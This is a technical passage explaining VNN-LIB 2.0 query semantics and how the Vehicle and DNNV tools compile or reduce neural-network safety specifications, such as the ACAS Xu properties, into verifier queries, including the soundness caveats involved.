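A type checker can reject a badly formed query before any verification starts. The strictest rule is that all numbers in a calculation or comparison must have the same element type. For example, a query cannot add a `float16` to a `float32`, even though every `float16` value has an exact `float32` equivalent.

A constant has no type of its own and must fit the type of the variables around it, so 0.5 is valid next to a `float32` variable but would normally be invalid next to an `int32`. A comparison without variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is an error because nothing in it determines the type. People will rarely write such a comparison, but programs that generate queries may produce one when they simplify an expression, and must then remove it.

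The ban on mixing types limits the use of `isomorphic-to`, which lets two networks have different element types. Suppose the original network returns `float32` scores and its quantised version returns `int8` scores. An author can declare the two networks isomorphic but can't write an assertion that their scores differ by more than 0.1, because the subtraction would mix types. The comparison works if the quantised network still takes and returns `float32` numbers, as some quantised networks do.

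Assertions refer to a variable by its name alone, without the name of its network, but no printed rule stops two networks from both declaring an input called `X`. An assertion about `X` could then be ambiguous. The monotonicity example avoids this problem by using four different variable names.

### The meaning of a query

A verifier receives a query and a model file for each declared network. Imagine choosing a tensor for every declared input. Running the models on these tensors gives a value to every hidden variable and output, and each assertion then becomes true or false. The query is satisfiable if at least one choice makes all the assertions true. For a set of models M and assertions a₁ to aₙ, this means:

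there exist input tensors X such that a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are all true for M and X.

In the monotonicity example, one possible choice is X = (0.6, 0.2) and V = (0.7, 0.2). The models then give Y = (0.4, 0.2) and W = (0.5, 0.2). The first two assertions are true but the third is false, since 0.5 is not less than 0.4. The query is unsatisfiable because every other choice also makes at least one assertion false.

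This definition makes clear whether a file describes safe outputs or violations. For the earlier cruise-control network, the author must assert the unsafe outputs: `(or (< Y[0] -3.0) (> Y[0] 1.0))`.

A satisfying assignment consists only of inputs, because the models determine everything else. The 2026 competition followed the same principle. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ignored any outputs a tool included with its counterexample and recomputed them from the inputs.

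Each declared network has its own inputs. To give two networks the same image, the query's author has to assert that each pair of corresponding inputs is equal, which takes 784 equalities for a 28 × 28 image. Feeding an encoder's output into a decoder also requires an equality between each element of the encoder's output and the corresponding element of the decoder's input.

### Queries over the real numbers

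A query that declares its variables as `float32` concerns 32-bit numbers and the rounded arithmetic that the network theory assigns to the model. But many verifiers ignore rounding, so a property they prove may fail when the network runs on a computer.

Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers, but they did want users to agree to the risk. The standard therefore has a special type called `real`:

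```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
```

A user who chooses the `real` type allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound for the deployed network. A query that uses `real` must use it for every variable.

The formal definition of `real` builds a new network theory from an existing one, Ψ, such as the theory for ONNX, and a function that interprets each model as a calculation with exact real numbers. The new theory's only element type is `real`, and its tensors contain real numbers. Its models are the same files, but only their shapes have to match the declarations, because the number types inside the files no longer matter. The names of node outputs and the test for isomorphism stay the same. All the rules of VNN-LIB apply to the new theory just as they did to the old one, so `real` needs no separate grammar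 or semantics.

Somebody still has to supply the function that gives each model its real-number interpretation. This is easy for matrix multiplication and ReLU, but less obvious for an operator whose purpose is to round numbers or convert them to integers, as in a quantised network.

The `real` type also offers a way to compare networks with different number formats. Declaring every variable in the quantisation query as `real` makes the subtraction valid, but the answer then leaves out rounding, which the user may have wanted to check.

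### What the Agda version establishes

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Agda's types can express mathematical statements, and its compiler checks that each definition fits the others and covers every case. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) is a frozen copy of this work, which the team continues to develop.

The Agda version provides good evidence that the grammar, typing rules and semantics fit together, so that every well-typed query has a meaning. This checking is useful because people make mistakes when they write formal rules by hand. In the paper, for example, the typing rule for `isomorphic-to` ends with `equal-to`, apparently left over from copying the previous rule.

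It does not show that any verifier gives correct answers. It also does not define ONNX, since it takes the network theory as given. It could be a starting point for proofs about verifiers and translators, but somebody would have to write them.

Most verifiers will read queries with software that is also separate from the Agda version. The team provides a parser and type checker in C++, with versions for Python and Julia. Roy and colleagues describe the C++ library as compliant with the standard but do not report a proof. Even so, a shared parser should remove many of the differences that arose when each team wrote its own. Daggitt says the new parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

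The package *VNN-LIB Python* can rewrite a query as a list of alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. It can also convert a query to the format used in earlier competitions, which should help developers whose verifiers were built for that format. Rewriting a query as alternatives can make it much longer. Twenty assertions with two options each become more than a million alternatives, because the package lists every combination. Users should check the version number, since version 1.0 of the package reads VNN-LIB 2.0, while version 0.0.1 was for VNN-LIB 1.0.

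### Remaining restrictions and proposed extensions

The verifier reads the version of ONNX's operator list, or *opset*, from the model file, since the query does not include it, and chooses the network theory to match. If a query involves several files with different opsets, the verifier should currently reject it. This could easily happen when a team compares an old network with a retrained one exported by newer software, and the team would then have to convert one of the files. Roy and colleagues say that relaxing the rule for compatible opsets is under discussion. They also advise people to record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every result, which some currently fail to do.

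Verifiers do not have to support the whole language. The standard defines fragments, and a verifier can report through a common command-line interface which features it accepts. Developers can therefore adopt 2.0 before their verifiers can handle several networks or non-linear arithmetic.

One of the proposed extensions would let queries refer to a network's derivatives, which measure how quickly an output changes as an input changes. A user could then express monotonicity with one copy of the network instead of two, by requiring that the derivative of Y0 with respect to x0 never be negative. ReLU networks would need some care, because a ReLU has no derivative where its input is zero.

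Another proposal is a standard format for proof certificates, which a verifier could supply as evidence for an unsat answer. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof. The formal semantics is necessary for this because a checker needs an exact statement of what the certificate should prove.

Version 2.0 still lacks variables for quantities outside the network. SMT-LIB lets an author declare as many variables as a problem needs, but every variable in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query is an input, an output or a hidden value of a declared network. For example, an engineer may want to state a requirement about a distance in feet when the network receives only a rescaled number. The engineer or a translation program then has to rewrite the requirement in terms of the network's variables before a verifier can check it.

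## How is a requirement in engineering terms compiled into verifier queries?

ACAS Xu property 1 allows a score of at most 1,500 for "clear of conflict", but the networks in the standard benchmark return scores on a different scale. To convert a score to the network's scale, an engineer subtracts 7.518884 and divides by 373.94992, the constants in CAISAR's specification of the benchmark. The limit becomes

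(1500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.9911.

The inputs need converting too. The last column below comes from CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

| Quantity | Limits in property 1 | Subtract | Divide by | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
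| Angle to intruder | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's heading | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |
| "Clear of conflict" score | at most 1,500 | 7.518884 | 373.94992 | at most 3.9911 |

The distance of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6 on the network's scale, so somebody probably chose the scaled number first.

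A verifier receives only the last column. For an ONNX file that takes five numbers in a flat list, the VNN-LIB 2.0 query is:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.6) (<= X[0] 0.6798577687)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.5) (<= X[1] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] -0.5) (<= X[2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 0.45) (<= X[3] 0.5)))
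(assert (and (>= X[4] -0.5) (<= X[4] -0.45)))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.9911256459))
```

A reader cannot tell from this query that it concerns aircraft. The upper limit of 0.5 means 180 degrees for two angles and 1,200 feet per second for a speed. Checking 3.9911256459 requires the two scaling constants, which the query doesn't contain.

A scaling mistake can also produce a convincing result. If someone forgets to convert the limit and writes `(> Y[0] 1500.0)`, the verifier looks for a score above about 560,932 on the original scale, probably finds none, and returns unsat. Every tool has worked correctly, but the result doesn't establish property 1 because the query used the wrong limit.

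The right number also depends on the network file. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* uses versions of the same networks with the original units and reversed score signs, so the best advisory scores highest. For those files, property 1 requires a score of at least −1,500.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call this problem the embedding gap. It is the distance between the quantities people reason about and the vectors that a network receives and returns. An embedding function e converts a real situation p into the network's input, and an unembedding function u converts the network's output back into something meaningful. The engineer's requirement is about all three functions together:

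for all p, P(p) implies Q(u(f(e(p)))).

A verifier can check only statements about the network f, so someone has to find a property of f alone that guarantees the engineer's requirement. This takes a page of arithmetic for ACAS Xu, but it is harder for an image classifier, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Rescaling is an easy case because every scaled number still corresponds to a real quantity. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example where this isn't true, a no-or-yes input that the network receives as 0 or 1. A query can state that the input equals 0 or 1, but each such input doubles the number of cases, so ten of them produce 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1. If the verifier then returns unsat, the property holds for both real answers, but if it returns sat, the counterexample may contain a meaningless value such as 0.97.

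### The Vehicle language

Vehicle is a specification language and compiler meant to close this gap. The user writes the requirement in the original units, together with the functions that convert them, and the compiler works out the queries. (It can also turn the same file into a training objective or export it to a proof assistant.)

Here is a specification of local robustness for a classifier of handwritten digits, adapted from one that Cordeiro and colleagues print:

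```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Tensor Image [n]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

small : Image -> Bool
small p = forall i j . -epsilon <= p ! i ! j <= epsilon

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
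advises x i = forall j .
  j != i => classifier x ! i > classifier x ! j

robustAround : Image -> Label -> Bool
robustAround image label = forall p .
  small p and validImage (image + p) =>
    advises (image + p) label

@property
robustness : Tensor Bool [n]
robustness = foreach i .
  robustAround (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

The first two lines define the types `Image`, a 28 × 28 array of real numbers, and `Label`, a whole number from 0 to 9. Vehicle needs the shape of every tensor before it compiles anything, so it can reject a specification that refers to the eleventh score of a ten-score network.

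The lines that start with `@` link the specification to external files and values. `@network` gives the classifier's type, and the user supplies the ONNX file later, so the same specification can be used with many candidate networks. The user also supplies `epsilon`, the largest change allowed in any pixel, and the image and label files. Vehicle infers `n`, the number of images, from those files. VNN-LIB has no equivalent of these dataset declarations.

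The middle of the file defines functions. An exclamation mark selects an element, so `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row i and column j. `validImage` requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. `advises` requires label i to score strictly higher than every other label, so a tie counts as a failure.

Vehicle uses `forall` in two ways. In `small`, it covers a finite list of pixel positions, which the compiler can write out. In `robustAround`, it covers every possible change p to the image. That set is infinite, so a verifier has to handle this quantifier. The last lines state one property for each image in the dataset.

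Vehicle's tutorial uses ACAS Xu, and leaves property 1 as an exercise. One solution is:

```
@property
property1 : Bool
property1 = forall x .
  validInput x and
  x ! distanceToIntruder >= 55947.691 and
  x ! speed >= 1145 and
  x ! intruderSpeed <= 60 =>
  373.94992 * (acasXu (normalise x) ! clearOfConflict)
    + 7.518884 <= 1500
```

The limits now match those in the requirement, so an aviation engineer could check them without knowing how the network scales its inputs. The user still has to write the conversion, in `normalise` for the inputs and in the last two lines for the score, but only once, and can reuse it for all ten properties.

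The conversion can still be wrong. The tutorial gives the ownship's minimum speed as 0, so its `normalise` function divides that speed by 1,200. CAISAR's scaled limits imply a divisor of 1,100, which matches the minimum of 100 feet per second that MathWorks lists. A speed of 1,145 therefore becomes 0.4125 in the tutorial instead of 0.45. The tutorial's comments also label the distance and speeds as metric, although the numbers are in feet. Vehicle accepts all this because its types record a tensor's size but not its units.

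Even in a readable language, someone must decide what the English words in a requirement mean. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In Vehicle's tutorial, a score is lowest only if it is strictly below the others, so the property holds if "clear of conflict" ties for lowest. CAISAR's version counts a tied score as lowest, so the same tie violates the property. Both definitions are short enough for a reader to notice the difference.

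### Why VNN-LIB makes the compiler solve equations

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains how the compiler works. They revised the paper in February 2026 to target VNN-LIB 2.0. They say the compilers for two earlier languages, CAISAR's and the DNNV toolkit's DNNP, had never been described in print and avoided the hard cases by restricting what users could write.

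Their opening example is a network f with two inputs and one output. It asks whether two positive numbers a0 and a1 exist for which

f(a0 + a1, a0 − a1) > 0.

The paper calls a0 and a1 user variables, because they come from the user's requirement. The network's own inputs and outputs are network variables. SMT-LIB lets a query declare both kinds:

```
(declare-const a0 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
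(declare-const x0 Real)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

; (constraints that describe the network go here)

(assert (= x0 (+ a0 a1)))
(assert (= x1 (- a0 a1)))
(assert (and (> a0 0.0) (> a1 0.0) (> y 0.0)))
```

This is almost a word-for-word translation, and the solver has to work out how the variables relate. VNN-LIB has no user variables, so the compiler must get rid of a0 and a1 before it writes the query. It solves the two equations x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1, which gives

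a0 = 0.5(x0 + x1) and a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1),

and puts these expressions wherever a0 and a1 occurred:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

The requirement "both numbers are positive" limited each user variable separately, but it has become the condition that X[0] is greater than the absolute value of X[1]. A verifier that requires a separate range for each input cannot use this condition directly.

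### Negation, quantifiers and fresh variables

A slightly larger example shows how the compiler gets from a "for all" statement to a query. In the *Vehicle* paper, a network steers a car in a crosswind. It receives the last two readings of the car's distance from the centre of the road, a0 (current) and a1 (previous), in metres. The requirement is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output c satisfies

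−1.25 < c + 2·a0 − a1 < 1.25.

The network takes scaled inputs, so the specification first converts each reading a from metres to (a + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1.

The compiler begins with the quantifier. VNN-LIB can only ask whether something exists, so the compiler replaces "for all a, the requirement holds" with "it is not the case that some a breaks the requirement". It then pushes the negation inwards until it reaches the comparisons. Each "and" that it passes becomes an "or", each "or" becomes an "and", and each comparison turns into its opposite. The car's requirement becomes a search for readings within the permitted range for which

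c + 2·a0 − a1 ≤ −1.25 or c + 2·a0 − a1 ≥ 1.25.

This is the negation that people have to do by hand when they write VNN-LIB, including the change from strict to non-strict inequalities.

Next, the compiler removes the call to the network. It creates fresh variables X for the input and Y for the output, puts Y wherever the specification used the network's result, and records the equations X[0] = (a0 + 4)/8 and X[1] = (a1 + 4)/8. The same method works when one network feeds into another. For f(g(a)), the compiler creates a pair of variables for each network and records that the input of f equals the output of g.

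It then solves the recorded equations for the user variables. Here a0 = 8·X[0] − 4 and a1 = 8·X[1] − 4, so the limit of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 and the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The expression c + 2·a0 − a1 becomes Y[0] + 16·X[0] − 8·X[1] − 4. After moving the 4 to the other side, the query is:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

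(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (or
  (<= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 2.75)
  (>= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 5.25)))
```

In the 2025 paper, Vehicle wrote the two alternatives as separate queries for the verifier Marabou, in Marabou's own format.

Specifications can also contain "if" expressions. The compiler rewrites "if c then p else q" as "(c and p) or (not c and q)". If the two branches are numbers, it first moves the "if" outside the comparison, so "0 < (if c then s else t)" becomes "if c then 0 < s else 0 < t".

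### Whole tensors before single elements

Solving for two readings is easy, but a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels. The number of steps in Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so 784 unknowns take about 480 million steps.

Most specifications don't need this. In the robustness example, the network receives `image + p`, where `image` comes from the dataset and `p` is the user variable. The compiler records one equation between whole tensors, `X = image + p`, and rearranges it to `p = X − image`. One substitution then removes all 784 user variables.

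The compiler looks for a solution of this kind first. If it finds none, it tries each row of the tensor separately and, if that fails, each element. The example with (a0 + a1, a0 − a1) has to be solved element by element because each element of the network's input depends on both elements of a. The compiler can split tensors this way because it treats each one as a hierarchy of variables, with one for the whole tensor, one for each row and one for each element.

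The compiler can eliminate a variable using any equation in the specification, not just the ones that describe network inputs. If the user writes "f(u) ≤ 1 and u = v", the compiler replaces v with u. When an "or" gives a variable different solutions in different branches, such as v = x in one and v = x + 2 in another, the compiler makes a separate query for each branch.

VNN-LIB assertions cannot compare whole tensors, so the compiler must write out the individual elements, which it does only at the end. The final robustness query is therefore just as long as one written by hand.

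### Removing duplicate copies of the network

Creating new variables for every call to a network is simple but wasteful. The function `advises` compares the correct label's score with nine others and calls the classifier twice in each comparison, so it makes 18 calls, all on the same image. Each extra copy of the network can multiply the verifier's work, so a query with 18 copies would be impractical.

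Once the user variables have been eliminated, the compiler uses the remaining equations to find calls with equal inputs. Comparing only the text of the inputs would miss some of these. The compiler builds a graph whose nodes are the inputs, with an edge between any two that an equation makes equal, and merges calls whose inputs are connected. It also compares rows and elements, because two tensors are equal if all their parts are.

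Daggitt and colleagues test this on a deliberately awkward specification. It has three 2 × 2 user variables, u, v and w, and four calls to one network f:

- f(u) ≥ 0 and f(v) ≤ 1,
- f(w) ≥ 0,
- f(t) ≤ 1, where t takes its top row from w, its bottom-left element from u and its bottom-right element from v,
- u = v, and u and w have the same top row.

Since u equals v, the first two calls have the same input. The matrix t is also equal to u, because its top row matches and both elements of its bottom row come from u or v. Only w can differ, so two copies of the network are enough:

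```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f1
  (declare-input X real [2,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f1)
  (declare-input V real [2,2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (and (>= Y[0] 0.0) (<= Y[0] 1.0)))
(assert (>= W[0] 0.0))
(assert (== X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))
```

The subset of VNN-LIB that the paper targets doesn't include the `equal-to` line, so the paper's own version of this query leaves it out.

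A person could simplify this query further by removing the second copy of the network, because any X that satisfies the first assertion, 0 ≤ f(X) ≤ 1, also works as V. The compiler keeps that copy because it merges only inputs that must be equal.

### The tree of queries

One specification can produce several queries, so the compiler builds a tree of "and" and "or" nodes to record how their answers combine. Each leaf holds either a fixed truth value or a list of queries. A leaf that came from "exists" is true if at least one of its queries is satisfiable. A leaf that came from "for all" is true only if all of its queries are unsatisfiable.

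In a high-level language, sat can therefore mean that a requirement holds. For example, an engineer might add a sanity check that some valid input makes the network advise "clear of conflict", since a network that never gives this advice would pass property 3 trivially. If the verifier returns sat, the check passes. Vehicle goes through the tree, calls the verifier on each query and combines the answers, so users don't need to remember whether sat means that a given property holds or fails.

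When Vehicle finds a counterexample, it uses the equations it solved earlier to convert the network's inputs back to the user's variables. For property 3 on one of the ACAS Xu networks, the tutorial shows a counterexample that an engineer can understand straight away: a distance of about 1,800, a heading of 3.099997 radians, an ownship speed of 980 and an intruder speed of 960.

The values in the tutorial's counterexample also need checking. The heading is slightly below the specification's limit of 3.10, probably because of rounding. The speed is a bigger problem. The tutorial's `normalise` function turns 980 into 0.275, which the standard networks would interpret as 952.5 feet per second, well below the minimum of 980 in property 3. If the tutorial uses a standard network, its counterexample doesn't show a violation of property 3. The verdict is still right, since MathWorks also found that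 this network violates the property.

### How fast the compiler is

Daggitt and colleagues built the algorithm into Vehicle and timed it on a laptop processor. Compiling all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries took an average of 0.470 seconds over ten runs, excluding type-checking.

They also compiled a robustness specification and a monotonicity specification for networks with between 100 and 6,000 inputs. In both cases, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. No compiler could improve on this growth rate, because the number of assertions in the query grows at the same rate.

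To measure how much the whole-tensor method contributed, they changed the compiler to always split tensors into single elements. Compiling the robustness specification then quickly became impractical, even for relatively small networks. The paper's worst-case formula explains why. A 28 × 28 image gives 813 variables in the hierarchy (one image, 28 rows and 784 pixels), and if the compiler has to try each one against equations that involve all 784 pixels, it takes at least 637,000 steps.

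The good results therefore depend on how people write their specifications. If each network input mixes several user variables, as in the (a0 + a1, a0 − a1) example, the compiler has to use the slow method even for a large image. The paper argues that this is rare in published specifications, which is plausible, but it reports timings for only three kinds of specification. The largest input tested was far smaller than a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

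### Does the translation preserve meaning?

If the compiler makes a mistake, a verifier could correctly prove the wrong thing. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that this won't happen. Nearly every step rewrites one part of a formula without affecting the rest, so a reader can check each step separately. The exception is the step that handles equations for network inputs. The compiler collects these equations from wherever the network is called, even inside one branch of an "or", and applies them to the whole query. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is safe because each equation restricts only a variable that the compiler has just created, so it cannot change the meaning of anything else.

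They also argue that the algorithm is sound for any kind of number, including floating-point numbers, provided that the equation solver is sound for that kind of number. Ordinary algebra does not meet this condition for floating-point numbers, because their results are rounded. In the (a0 + a1, a0 − a1) example, take a0 = 1 and a1 = one billionth. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum and the difference both round to 1, so the network receives (1, 1). But the compiled query rules out (1, 1), because solving for a1 gives 0.5(1 − 1) = 0, and a1 has to be positive. If (1, 1) were the only input with a positive output, the verifier would return unsat even though a suitable a0 and a1 exist. In 2025 the Vehicle team acknowledged that the language treated all networks as if they used real numbers.

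The sources conflict on how much of the compilation has been formally proved. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported that they had proved in Agda that compilation to verifier queries is sound. The February 2026 revision of the algorithm paper leaves "a fully formal proof of soundness" to future work. Such a proof would have to start from a network theory and the semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, which was then only two months old. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) counts the Vehicle compiler among the programs that users have to trust. The most likely explanation is that the Agda proof covers a simpler mathematical model of the compiler, not the optimised algorithm or the Haskell program that implements it.

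### Specifications the compiler rejects

The compiler cannot handle alternating quantifiers, where a "for all" contains an "exists" or the other way round. One example is the requirement that for every situation some safe manoeuvre exists. Its negation is "some situation exists in which all manoeuvres are unsafe", and a VNN-LIB query cannot express the "all". The compiler can handle an "exists" directly inside another "exists", and it can handle side-by-side quantifiers by putting them in different leaves of the tree.

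The compiler also rejects a specification if its built-in algebra software cannot solve for the user variables. A solver for linear equations can undo rescaling but not squaring, which would need a solver for quadratic equations.

Some linear conversions also cause trouble, because they discard information. Suppose a network receives only the sum of two positive sensor readings, x = a0 + a1. The compiler can replace a0 with x − a1, but no equation is left to determine a1, so the published algorithm stops with an error. Shrinking a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels causes the same problem with more variables. In the sensor example, a1 can be eliminated because a value satisfying both a1 > 0 and x − a1 > 0 exists exactly when x > 0. This is an instance of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for removing variables from linear inequalities, which the 2025 paper lists among the methods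 Vehicle uses.

Even when compilation succeeds, the verifier may not accept the resulting queries. The algorithm allows non-linear conditions on user variables, such as a limit on a0·a1, but few verifiers support them. Marabou, the only verifier that the 2025 and 2026 descriptions of Vehicle mention, accepts only linear conditions, so Vehicle also has to report an error for specifications that produce non-linear ones.

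Finding the cause of such an error can be hard, because some specifications are more than 300 lines long and the offending multiplication may be several functions away from the property. To help, Vehicle runs its type-checker on the specification a second time, using different rules that track whether each expression is linear and which quantifiers it contains, and uses the result to explain how the error arose.

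Daggitt and colleagues call both restrictions unavoidable with current verifiers. This is convincing for alternating quantifiers, but less so for conversions that the compiler cannot undo. The compiler has to undo conversions only to remove the user variables from the query. Adding the conversion to the network as extra layers, as CAISAR does, makes the user variables the network's inputs, so the compiler no longer has to undo it.

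## How can part of a property be built into the network so that more verifiers accept it?

Extra layers in front of a network can do calculations that would otherwise be part of the specification, such as adding two sensor readings. Layers added after the network can do the same for conditions on the outputs.

The LinearizeNN and electrical-grid benchmark proposers made changes like this to their own networks. Two toolkits, DNNV from the University of Virginia and CAISAR from CEA-List, automate such changes.

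### A property in DNNP

DNNV users write properties in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. Here is local robustness for the two-input network with outputs Y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1) and Y1 = ReLU(x1):

```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
x = np.array([[0.6, 0.2]])
e = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)

Forall(
    x_,
    Implies(
        (x - e) <= x_ <= (x + e),
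        argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x)),
    ),
)
```

The user supplies the ONNX file and the value of epsilon on the command line. `argmax` returns the position of the highest score. Since `N(x)` has a known input, DNNV runs the network and gets label 0. The input of `N(x_)` is unknown, so DNNV includes that call in the problem it gives the verifier.

The expected label here comes from the network, so if the network misclassifies an image, the property requires the same wrong label for nearby images. A user who wants the correct label can load it from a dataset, because a DNNP file can import any Python package. In an example by Shriver and colleagues, the specification loads a clothing image with the same package that developers use for training and rescales it with the same mean and standard deviation, which avoids writing the preprocessing twice. But the property's meaning then depends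 on the Python code that the file runs.

DNNP does little about the embedding gap. According to DNNV's documentation, an unknown input to a network must be a bare symbol such as `x_`, so a user cannot write `N((a - mean) / std)` for an unknown image `a` and has to rescale each limit in Python instead.

### Simplifying the network

Before translating anything, DNNV rewrites the network to use operators that more verifiers support. Its main target is batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each value using statistics recorded during training. Suppose one layer computes

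z = w·x + b

and batch normalisation then computes s·(z − m) + t, where s, m and t are fixed after training. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

(s·w)·x + s·(b − m) + t.

This is again a weight times x plus a constant, so DNNV can delete the batch normalisation and change the weight and constant in the layer before it. With z = 2x + 1, s = 0.5, m = 3 and t = 2, the merged layer computes x + 1. Neurify and Marabou did not support batch normalisation, but could read such networks after this change.

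If no suitable layer precedes the batch normalisation, DNNV turns it into a convolution, which more tools accept. Six other simplifications remove operations that do nothing, merge neighbouring layers, or move operations to where a verifier expects them. All of them preserve the network's function in exact arithmetic, but the merged weights are rounded differently from the originals, so floating-point results can change slightly.

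### Reducing an output condition to a choice of label

Some verifiers accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for instance, accepts only local robustness. DNNV's property reduction adds layers to the network that check the output condition and output one of two labels, "no violation" or "violation". A robustness verifier can then check that the extended network always outputs "no violation".

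Take the two-input network again, with each input allowed to move by up to 0.05 from (0.6, 0.2), and a new requirement: whenever Y0 is at least 0.4, Y1 must be below 0.22. DNNV negates the requirement, which gives two conditions that a violation must meet together:

Y0 ≥ 0.4 and Y1 ≥ 0.22.

The first added layer has one ReLU for each condition:

h0 = ReLU(0.4 − Y0)  
h1 = ReLU(0.22 − Y1)

Each ReLU returns zero if its condition holds and otherwise returns the amount by which the condition fails. The second added layer produces two scores:

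Z0 = h0 + h1  
Z1 = 0

Z0 is zero exactly when both conditions hold, so an input violates the requirement exactly when Z0 fails to exceed Z1. Three inputs show the possible cases:

| Input | Y0 | Y1 | h0 | h1 | Z0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No violation |
| (0.55, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | No violation |
| (0.65, 0.23) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Violation |

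The extended network picks label 0 at the original point, and the new property requires it to pick label 0 throughout the permitted square, which is ordinary local robustness. A verifier should return sat, and the counterexample (0.65, 0.23) also breaks the original requirement.

The same construction handles any output condition made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". DNNV first writes the negated property as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. It then writes the output conditions in each set as Ay ≤ b, where y is the network's output, A is a matrix and b is a vector. The first added layer computes ReLU(Ay − b), and the second sums the results.

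In an example from Shriver and colleagues, a clothing classifier that labels an image a coat must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker". The classifier has ten labels, so a violation must meet ten conditions: "coat" scores at least as high as each of the nine others, and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". The reduction therefore adds ten ReLUs. Without it, MIPVerify could not have checked this property.

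Each alternative gets its own extended network, and the property holds only if the verifier proves all the resulting problems. For robustness with ten labels, a verifier that needs the reduction receives nine problems.

Shriver and colleagues prove that the reduced problems together are equivalent to the original, but the proof depends on how ties and strict inequalities work. Z0 is a sum of ReLUs and can never fall below zero, so every violation appears as an exact tie between Z0 and Z1, and the query must count ties as failures. A tool that searched only for inputs where label 1 scores strictly higher would return unsat for every reduced property, including false ones.

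Strict inequalities in the negated property need a different adjustment, because the form Ay ≤ b cannot express them. DNNV replaces "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. For ACAS Xu property 1 in its original units, a violation is a score above 1,500, which becomes a score of at least about 1,500.00012, the next 32-bit number. No 32-bit score lies between the two, but real numbers do, so a verifier that ignores rounding could miss a violation in that gap. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of an empty gap fails for real numbers, though an error of this size will rarely matter.

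When a verifier reports a violation, DNNV runs the network on the reported input and checks that the result breaks the property. This protects users from false alarms that the added layers might cause, but not from a wrong unsat result.

### How many more pairings worked

Shriver and colleagues tested the approach on the 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks of their survey. Of the 223 feasible pairings of verifier and benchmark, 68 (30%) worked without extra software and 166 (74%) worked with DNNV. The number of benchmarks Planet could run rose from 5 to 16, and the number nnenum could run rose from 1 to 13. Connecting all 13 verifiers took about 2,000 lines of code, ranging from 89 lines each for BaB and BaBSB to 437 for Planet.

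Most of the remaining gaps came from the networks. Reluplex could not handle convolutions, and many tools could not handle residual connections. DNNV also failed on the Collision Detection benchmark, which some verifiers could already run. Its network applies max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, to a flat list, and the team could not express this in ONNX.

In this study, a verifier "supported" a benchmark if it could run on it, even if it could not finish within a useful time. The total also combines file translation, network simplification and property reduction, so it does not show how much the added layers contributed. Many of the benchmarks contained only local robustness properties, for which translating the files may have been enough.

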